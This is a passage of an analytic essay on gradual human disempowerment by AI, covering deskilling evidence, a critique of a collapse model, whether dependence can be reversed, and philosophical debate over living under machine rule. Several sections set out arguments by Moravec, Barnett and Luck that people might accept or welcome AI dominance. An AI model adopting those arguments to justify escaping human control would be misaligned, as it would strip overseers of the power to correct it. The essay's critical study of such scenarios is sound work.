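Duvenaud replies that advice doesn't remove competition. A defence minister's honest AI adviser could warn her that an automated army would make the government less dependent on its citizens, but it would also have to tell her that the neighbouring country was automating its own. He told Wiblin that politicians would keep promising human oversight and keep finding that they couldn't maintain it. The advice would also go to whoever owned the system, and a company's adviser might correctly report that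 replacing staff was good for the company.

But the same adviser could help the two countries negotiate and check that each was keeping its word. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. So the two sides in this debate disagree mostly about which AI will do faster, make agreements easier to reach or make them harder to keep. Real negotiations could provide early evidence, for example if governments or firms with AI advisers reached more agreements, and kept them longer, than those without.

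### Voters could act while they still have leverage

While their work still has value, people could use that leverage, and in democracies their votes, to guarantee themselves a share of what machines produce. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Autor and Kausik warn that democracy could be in danger if workers own little capital, but point to Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national investment fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

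Kulveit and colleagues would say that this shifts the burden onto the state. Duvenaud also thinks a universal income would turn citizens against one another. He told Wiblin that people who create their own wealth don't make their neighbours poorer, but people sharing a fixed sum of public money would be like baby birds in a nest, because food for one means less for the others. They would have a reason to want their neighbours to have less of a voice. He conceded that people could instead unite to demand a larger total, and pensioners already do something like this.

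The form of the guarantee could matter as much as its size. A government can cut a monthly payment in its next budget. Taking back shares that citizens already hold would usually be harder, because it would mean seizing property. Citizens could also vote their shares. Both arrangements rely on courts and officials to enforce them. Norway's fund shows that a democracy can share out wealth that few of its citizens produced, but Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Nobody has yet seen whether such a fund would survive in a country that no longer needed its people in those roles.

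## When can dependence on machines no longer be undone?

A country that no longer needed its people could still reverse its dependence on machines if it could do without them for long enough to rebuild the old ways of working. It might fail because people have lost the skills, because an interruption would do more harm than they could bear, or because nobody has the authority and organisation to make the switch. Butler asked only whether people could give up their machines. That question doesn't distinguish between these barriers, which need different remedies.

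Dependence on machines is harder to undo once people have lost the skills to work without them. If a ship's officers have only ever navigated by satellite, having a sextant aboard won't help them when the signal fails. They would need months of practice to use it, and a teacher if one can still be found.

It can be hard to stop using a machine even when people still know how to work without it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a clinic reduced its staff to match, then to go back it would need about 1.8 times (1 ÷ 0.56) the reading hours its remaining radiologists could provide, and it would probably find fewer cancers.

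Authority and organisation can disappear while the skills survive. Suppose a region replaces its ambulance dispatchers with software. The old dispatchers live nearby, remember the work and would do it for modest pay. But the office that employed them has closed, the law now lets only certified software assign ambulances, and each of the five hospitals thinks another one can order a return to human dispatchers. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) describe a milder form of this problem, in which people who only review what machines propose may stay responsible on paper, but it becomes hard to say who actually decides. Sienicki and Sienicki list three safeguards: effective decision rights, a replacement for the machine and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The region has only the replacement, its former dispatchers.

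### What happens to unused skills

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas. They compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

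In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) gives several reasons for caution about the study. The patients before and after differed somewhat, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, other differences may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9%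 to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI was statistically significantly different from its rate before, though the trial could have missed a modest loss.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would make it more like a bad habit than a lost ability.

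Students who practise with AI can fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse when they later worked alone. A second version with instructions to protect learning improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

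Adults show a similar pattern over short periods. In randomized trials with 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse without it afterwards and gave up more readily (Liu, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

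These results matter more for a slow process than the colonoscopy results do. A doctor who is out of practice can regain the skill, but someone who never learned a subject has to start from the beginning, and eventually nobody may be left to teach it.

Pilots have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. None had been practising navigation by radio beacon without the flight computer.

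Pilots' manual flying skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence but believed they were still highly skilled.

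### A model of collapse

All these losses are partial. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to work out when such a loss would feed on itself. In their model, *H* stands for human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and not for influence, as it does in Sienicki and Sienicki. *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, and *K* is machine ability relative to human ability. Two equations give the rates at which capability and delegation change:

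d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the equation for capability, people learn at a rate set by *α*, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already have some skill. A small constant *ε*, usually 0.01, means they can relearn even from nothing, for example through schooling. They forget at a rate set by *β*, and faster the more they delegate. In the equation for delegation, people hand over more work when the machine is better than they are, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, where *D̄* is the average level of delegation and *δ* is the strength of social pressure.

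As long as *K* is below 1, a society can settle into either of two stable states. People either have full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0) or have no capability and delegate everything (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). A society that drifts slightly away from either state tends to return to it, so the outcome depends on where the society starts.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. When *K* was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold near 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

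The equations alone contain no such threshold, since full capability remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that random variation pushes simulated people into dependence earlier. The starting point probably matters too, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so a machine at 0.85 is already better than most of them. When Park and colleagues start the equations at 0.95 with almost no delegation, capability stays close to 1 for every *K* below 1.

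### Did the collapse happen?

Park and colleagues estimate *K* for real systems by dividing the systems' scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by human scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. At that level, people in the simulation keep less than 5% of their full capability. The studies of doctors and students found much smaller losses, the largest about a fifth.

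This doesn't refute the model, because its steps have no fixed length in time. If one step is a week, 200 steps from March 2023 end in January 2027, and the collapse should already be obvious. If one step is a year, the collapse could take until the 2220s. Test scores may also overstate what a machine can do at work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so the real *K* may have been lower.

People may also delegate less readily than the model assumes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't. The doctors with access evidently didn't hand the diagnosis over to it. This was only one trial with written cases, and doctors may trust such systems more as they get used to them.

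The evidence behind the forgetting rates is thin. For most of the skills they consider, Park and colleagues calculate *β* from a single measured decline, and one free number can always fit one measurement. They convert the Polish drop of 21% over twelve weeks into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. If detection kept falling at that rate, it would drop by 64% in a year and 95% in three. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' detection without AI. Continued learning would slow the fall in the full model, and the doctors may have gained experience over the three years, but the projected and observed results are very far apart.

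Some of the other measurements don't show forgetting. The Turkish students did worse than classmates who had practised without AI, but that doesn't mean they lost 17% of what they once knew. Park and colleagues also treat pilots' 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability.

Park and colleagues' best data are school mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, 102 data points in all. The capability equation fits these well with three adjustable numbers, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. But other things changed in schools over those years, and the series ends before GPT-4 came out. A good fit to a slow decline doesn't show that a sudden collapse will follow. Park and colleagues accept this and call their threshold a hypothesis.

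Many readers will object that delegating one task frees people to get better at another. In a version of the model with two skills, this is true while machines are good at only one of them, but people lose both skills once machines are good at both.

### How long is "irreversible"?

Park and colleagues describe total dependence as practically irreversible, because people with near-zero capability have almost nothing to build on. They put the recovery timescale at about 1/(*αε*), which would be 1,000 years at a learning rate of *α* = 0.1 a year and *ε* = 0.01.

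Solving their equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating completely, *D* = 0 and the forgetting term disappears. Starting from no capability, the time to reach a level *H* is then:

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] ÷ [*α*(1 + *ε*)]

For *H* = 0.5 this is ln(102) ÷ 0.101, or about 46 years. The figure of 1,000 years would hold only if people kept learning as slowly as they did at the start. In the equation, learning speeds up as capability grows, much as people who have mastered a trade can each train several more. Reaching a tenth of full capability takes about 25 years, and reaching half takes only another 21.

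The paper contains the same mistake with other numbers. At a learning rate of 0.05, it gives the time to reach one half as roughly 2,000 units, but the equation gives about 92. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8, which matches the equation if people start with a capability of 0.01 instead of zero.

The answer also depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for a society relearning a lost skill. The estimate from the school data is 0.013. If that is per year, recovery to one half would take about 350 years. But children with teachers learn mathematics from nothing in about a decade, so a rate fitted to small changes in national averages is probably a poor guide to relearning.

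Recovery would take 46 years to reach the halfway point, which is longer than most careers, so few of the people who began it would still be working by then. But the skill would be recovering, so losing it isn't by itself a point of no return, even in a model built to show how it could be.

However, the formula assumes that people stay off the machines for all 46 years, which is the hardest part. In the delegation equation, the pressure to delegate is strongest when people are least capable. A clinic would have to let its trainees read mammograms badly while a machine that reads them well sat idle. A firm would lose customers throughout the interruption, and a state might lose a war. The combination of barriers could make dependence permanent, because lost skills lengthen the interruption, a longer interruption does more harm, and somebody needs enough authority to keep it going.

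### Keeping a way back

Required practice is the most direct way to maintain skills. In the simulation with *K* = 0.9, people who use AI except during occasional failures end with a capability of 0.159. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without it raises this to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe that as 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full competence, so if the model were right, one working day a week without AI would be far too little. Even two days in five raises capability only to 0.528.

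Aviation has required practice for decades. Under American rules, pilots who haven't flown for six months can't fly on instruments alone. The limit for flying by sight is longer, almost two years, because the mental skills of instrument flying fade sooner. Airline pilots fly often enough to meet such limits, but automation does much of the work, and watching it is a poor substitute for flying. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without automated guidance. Practice therefore has to include the thinking, such as navigating without the flight computer.

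Employers can discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's data monitoring. An airline could fix this by treating small deviations during declared practice as training.

The design of the tools also matters. The Turkish students with the protective version of the chatbot still learned most of what they would have learned without a chatbot. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but a tool that makes people try first would probably do little harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cautions that although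 limiting ready-made answers may protect learning, no such design has yet made people better at working alone than they would have been without AI.

Drills without AI, like the temporary disconnections that Winner proposed, can test the other barriers as well as skill. In another of Park and colleagues' simulations, perfectly reliable AI leaves people with a capability of 0.127, while AI that is unavailable a quarter of the time leaves them with 0.346. A planned drill gives people the same practice when they are ready for it, which is safer than having a hospital's systems fail that often. It would also show whether anyone knows who can order the switch to working without AI. Drills have to last long enough to expose staff shortages, though. A screening clinic short of radiologists could get through a single day on overtime, but unread mammograms would pile up only after a week or two.

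A fallback system can make an interruption less damaging, provided it doesn't fail along with the main one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on shared models or infrastructure may fail together. A second AI system from the same supplier, in the same data centre, would be a poor fallback for the ambulance region. A radio channel, a paper map and a rota of paid dispatchers would be slower but would still work if the software failed. They would cost money every year without producing anything, so firms under competitive pressure would tend to drop them unless the law required everyone to keep them.

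Training programmes, written procedures and apprenticeships also shorten recovery. In the model, they raise *ε*, the ability to relearn from nothing. At a learning rate of 0.1 a year, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the time to reach half capability from 46 years to 23. Maintaining these programmes may be much cheaper than keeping everyone in practice, because a country needs only enough teachers to start again.

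To protect human authority, Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should never make decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure. They would also bar AI from directly controlling critical resources and from expanding its own powers without outside approval. They offer a theorem that these limits keep people in control, but the proof largely assumes that the limits hold, and they acknowledge that the drive for efficiency gradually erodes them.

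Their rule also misses losses that happen in small steps. Closing a dispatch office is easy to reverse while another region still has one. Only closing the last office is hard to undo, and the official who orders it may not know it is the last. A government could keep a register of who can still do each essential job without AI. Before another office closes, it could also require an estimate of how long restoring the service would take.

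## Would subordination be a catastrophe if people lived well?

A country might not bother to keep the ability to regain control if life under the machines was comfortable. In his 1863 letter to The Press, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. In the Standard Ebooks edition of *Erewhon*, the philosopher attributes this opinion to fellow citizens who are ready to accept the machines' rule, and gives their reasons.

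They point out that people treat their domestic animals kindly and give them whatever they think is best for them. Machines that still depended on people would treat them the same way, except that they wouldn't eat them. Most people care more about comfort than glory, so they would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing for less money, especially if it came gradually. Refusing these benefits because the machines gained even more would be mere envy.

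The philosopher's answer is much weaker than this argument. He says the thought that anything could surpass his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remotest ancestors were not human, which would destroy his self-respect if he believed it. But his remotest ancestors were not human, as Darwin had argued in *The Descent of Man* the year before *Erewhon* came out, and people who accept this mostly go on respecting themselves. Butler probably expected readers to notice this. Pride in one's species also gives people who don't feel it no reason to object to being surpassed.

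The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit (2026) discusses in *Domination and Subordination*, makes a more defensible complaint about rank. He holds that every person has a claim against being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. But he applies this only to relationships between individual people, and thinks it a category mistake to say that a person ranks below a collective body. His objection therefore doesn't obviously cover a person who ranks below a planning system.

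### When horses stopped being useful

Those who would accept the machines' rule see no need to worry about human happiness, but only as long as people remain "in any way profitable to the machines". Farm horses show what can happen when that condition fails. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87%, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). The number of tractors, which replaced them, rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026).

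Farmers didn't need to dislike horses for this to happen. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South that found replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The decline also sped up, with numbers falling by 44% in the twenty years to 1940, 46% in the next ten, and 57% in the eight years after that.

In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses turned about 19,000 horses and mules into animal food. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to almost half of that year's fall in the horse and mule population, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Butler had mentioned horses and dogs together, but by then people no longer needed these horses and were feeding them to pets they were fond of. If machines stopped needing people, as the participation argument expects, how well people lived would depend on whether the machines were fond of them.

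These figures count animals, so they are weak evidence of how the animals lived. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year, so the surviving animals may have had easier lives than their predecessors. Numbers have also recovered slowly since a low point in the 1970s, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. The comparison shows that having once been useful is a poor guarantee of kind treatment. But horses never owned the tractors or voted on farm policy, and people might secure other guarantees while they still can.

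Fondness might not last either. Suppose machines that care for people have a 1% chance in each decade of ceasing to care, and people have no way to overrule them. The chance that the machines still care after five centuries is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The 1% figure is invented, but any constant risk adds up this way. If people could overrule the machines, they would correct course after a bad decade.

### Permission and liberty

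That argument treats human control as insurance against bad treatment. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different objection, which would apply even if the machines were certain to treat people well. He holds that a person is free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving them about it. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics might let her say what she likes at election time. She would have permission to speak but not liberty, because the employer could withdraw the permission.

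The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests this idea on a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so the master interferes with him less and less. The slave's life improves, but few people would say that he is becoming free. On this view, people who want freedom should reduce the master's power, since improving his character isn't enough. For Pettit, people need enough security in the choices that matter, such as where to live and whom to associate with, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They don't need protection against every trivial interference.

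Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow replies that a pet has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it. People would still be unfree even if a friendly AI asked them what they wanted and listened carefully to the answers. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a machine far more intelligent than people.

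A legal right to overrule the machines wouldn't settle the matter, since the minister who tried to reopen the hospitals had every formal power she needed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares the machines with independent central banks, which make decisions that voters can't veto. That arrangement is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. If the machines' power came from a huge gap in ability, replacing officials or narrowing mandates might not reduce it.

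An outsider might find it hard to tell freedom from domination, because people who never overrule their machines may be content with them or may know that overruling them wouldn't work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the reason people don't use their veto is what matters. A drill could help identify that reason. If a town overruled its traffic system for a week on some harmless matter and the order took effect, its residents would have some evidence that they had consented to the system's decisions the rest of the year.

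Pettit's account may not cover every case of gradual disempowerment, because a dominator must be an agent and must know that it has the power to interfere. If no machine or official understood that the systems that sold the country's bonds could stop a minister, then nobody dominated her, even though the hospitals stayed shut. Pettit allows that a group can dominate, so his objection would apply if an automated ministry or fund acted as an agent in its own right. Otherwise people would be more like farmers who depend on a world market they can't control than like slaves, and it would take a different argument to explain what they had lost.

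### Might people want a master who was always right?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but doubts that this would have to be bad. People couldn't overrule God either, so by Sparrow's reasoning they should hope that God doesn't exist, yet many believers and unbelievers hope that God exists.

Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that plans to destroy every alien civilisation able to threaten its luxury. The plan succeeds if humanity's AI can never act against human interests, but an AI that can step in prevents the slaughter. Luck thinks the future where the AI steps in is plainly better, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons. Parents similarly have power over their children that the children can't control, and few people want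 to abolish it.

Luck's alien example works because he stipulates that the AI is right. People living under a real one would have to trust that it was right, and a mistaken AI could sound just as sure. Parents also make mistakes, but courts can remove a child from a dangerous home, and most children grow up and leave. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. But his argument shows that domination can be better than some uses of freedom, so an objection to subordination can't rest on freedom alone.

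### What counts as an existential catastrophe

People who live well under machines might still lose something if they can't change the arrangement. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions compare the future people get with the futures they could have had, so a comfortable population could still have suffered a catastrophe.

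Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and two of his types resemble gradual disempowerment. In one, nobody wants the outcome, but competition prevents anyone from escaping it. In the other, most people want it, perhaps because they can't see what is wrong with it. Butler's contented citizens would belong to the second type if they were wrong to be content.

Chin and colleagues give a reason to expect such mistakes to last. They warn that an irreversible loss of control could erode humanity's ability both to set goals and to achieve them. Suppose a prosperous slave-owning state had made its laws permanent in 1750. Later generations might have grown far richer, but they could never have abolished slavery and might never have wanted to.

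This argument depends on the loss being permanent. A century of machine rule that people could then end would be a serious misfortune at most. The argument also assumes that people left to themselves would eventually do better than the machines, which isn't certain. Neither definition is limited to the human species. Machines could count as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that people create. If machines took over and made the future very good, the result might count as a success under both definitions.

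### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that "artificial progeny" would usurp the human race, but that this would not be oblivion. In *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as children of human minds, which would learn people's skills and share their values. Parents hope their children will go further than they did, so on this view people should want the machines to surpass them. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports that he also expected people to enjoy a long and wealthy retirement.

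A parent's pride makes sense because the child has a life that can go well. Moravec must therefore assume that machines will have such lives too, and no accepted test can yet show whether they do. Bostrom thought it possible that competition would favour machines with no experience at all, and such machines could not benefit from anything they inherited from us.

Moravec must also assume that the children will keep their parents' values. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he expected robots to develop purposes of their own while becoming indispensable. When an interviewer objected that his plan to restrain robot companies by law looked unstable, he agreed and said everything would depend on how people created it, according to an exchange reproduced by Elon University. His welcome of the machines therefore depends on one generation's engineering, and people could not revoke it later.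 It also ignores consent, since many people would not choose these heirs.

### The decline of the aristocracy

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett puts more weight on consent and law. On 30 January 2025, replying to the forum post in which Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper, he argued that a peaceful decline in human power could be a good thing. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence through the Industrial Revolution. Hardly anyone now regrets that. Many aristocrats went on living well, because the economy was growing and others could gain without taking from them. Most other people were better off, and their interests counted too. Barnett thinks the interests of AI systems might also count, and he objects only to AI systems taking power by force.

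He had already criticised the word "disempowerment" as vague in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argued that receiving less than 1% of world income while having a high standard of living would be very different from destitution. He expects people to live on property and investments, as pensioners do, under laws that protect them. Any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, but usually has nothing to fear.

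The comparison with the aristocracy works best as a warning that losing relative power is not always a disaster. But aristocrats lost their privileges to people who then shared the same courts and, eventually, the same vote. By the definition used here, the aristocrats were never subordinate, because they kept an equal share in the power to overrule the government. People living alongside machines would be in the same position only if they also kept an equal share.

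Pensioners have similar protection. Workers expect to grow old, and many have parents who draw a pension, so they have reasons to keep the law that protects it. Machines would have neither reason. Critics on the forum asked whether chimpanzees could have set up laws that kept people out of their forests. Barnett must assume either that the machines would keep obeying laws they could rewrite, or that people could stop them from rewriting those laws.

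If he is right about machine minds, there is also a moral objection to human control. *The Veto Variable* points out that a human veto, usable at any time and for any reason, is the arbitrary power that Pettit condemns. If machines were among the beings this principle protects, people would be dominating them. The paper leaves that problem open. One response would be to give machines and people equal standing under laws that neither could change alone, but that equality would be hard to maintain if one side were much more capable.

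### Choosing to hand over control

People might also give up control freely, for reasons that don't depend on any claim about machine minds. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, argues that freedom is valuable mainly as a means of getting what one wants, so he should defer to anything that knows what he wants better than he does. He was defending the Culture, the fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vastly superior machines look after people. Another reader replied that the people in the Culture are pets, even if they are loved.

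People can defer to someone else and still be fully free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back tomorrow. A city could hand control of its water supply to a machine on similar terms, with a notice period long enough to prevent panicky decisions.

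If Bob could keep the keys no matter what Andrea said, he would become her master, even though she originally consented. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. A whole society's consent is even harder to rely on, because some members would have voted against the handover and later generations would never have voted.

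Consent could also lose its meaning even if people kept the right to withdraw it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who let AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote, and become "happy slaves". People who had never made such choices would be poor judges of whether the AI was choosing well. For delegation to remain free, each generation would therefore need the right to end it, enough practice in making decisions to know whether it wanted to, and enough working skill to survive the transition.

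## Would societies resist before it was too late?

People could keep the right and the skill to end machine rule and never use them. Jedlička, who objected that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, expects societies to start resisting much earlier. His August 2026 paper criticises *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology drives most of the change. Jedlička sees this thinking in Kulveit and colleagues and in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on slow build-ups to collapse. He argues that they extend today's technical and economic trends while assuming that people will keep thinking and behaving as they do now.

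He thinks these scenarios leave out feedback that checks a change. For example, layoffs can provoke a strike that ends in a contract limiting layoffs.

### The storm of 2040

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* sets its main scenario in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Kasirzadeh calls this the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

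In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have recovered from the blackout if the earlier harms had not used up its resilience.

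Jedlička's charge is a little unfair to this scenario, because Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance. Their resistance fails, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. Her diagram of rising risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, but she also describes a threshold beyond which the feedback that normally checks the damage can no longer contain it.

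The objection that societies would resist in time is stronger against Kasirzadeh than against Kulveit and colleagues. Mass unemployment and constant surveillance hurt people, who can easily find someone to blame. In the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment, a former clerk with a good pension might have lost most of her influence but have little reason to riot.

### How people might push back

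Jedlička's first mechanism is interpretation, meaning that people will respond to what they believe AI is doing. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. After a round of layoffs, the public's response will depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether people think it did.

People who share a grievance may then organise. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The Luddites lost after Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, judged the Swing rioters far more successful, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Labour in southern England was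 so cheap that the machines saved farmers little money, and some gave them up willingly.

More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and, after almost five months, won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed them. Jedlička expects many of the workers whom AI displaces to be skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies and everyone whose living depends on them.

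Feelings about machines could divide people further. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines may defend them. Others may feel that the machines are taking away a freedom and try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

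Countries would respond differently because their institutions differ. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections might soften the shock of job losses, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Early decisions could also be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks by setting a standard that trains there still use.

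Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence takes off and transforms society. Jedlička argues that society could transform before the takeoff. If enough people expect it, their fear or enthusiasm might redirect AI development, so forecasting superintelligence could help prevent it. He defines the social singularity strictly, so protest or a delayed product launch wouldn't count by itself.

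Not all of these mechanisms would help people keep their influence. Lock-in would preserve a bad arrangement as well as a good one, and attachment to machines would discourage people from overruling them. Jedlička grants that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. He doesn't say when each mechanism would outweigh the others, so his paper gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely but doesn't show that people would stop it.

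### Does AI spread slowly enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject determinism, but they rely more on delay than on revolt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making products and choosing to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast laboratories advance.

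In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, which gives employers, courts and legislators many chances to intervene. They cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, though for many this meant transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and rules on medical devices discourage doctors from delegating more to AI, but an insurance company settling small claims has fewer such restraints.

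Surveys from 2026 partly support them. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. It had spread through workplaces about three times as fast as personal computers did. But workers used it during only 5.3% of all working hours. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* gave an earlier estimate of 0.5% to 3.5%, so the share has grown by at least half but is still small.

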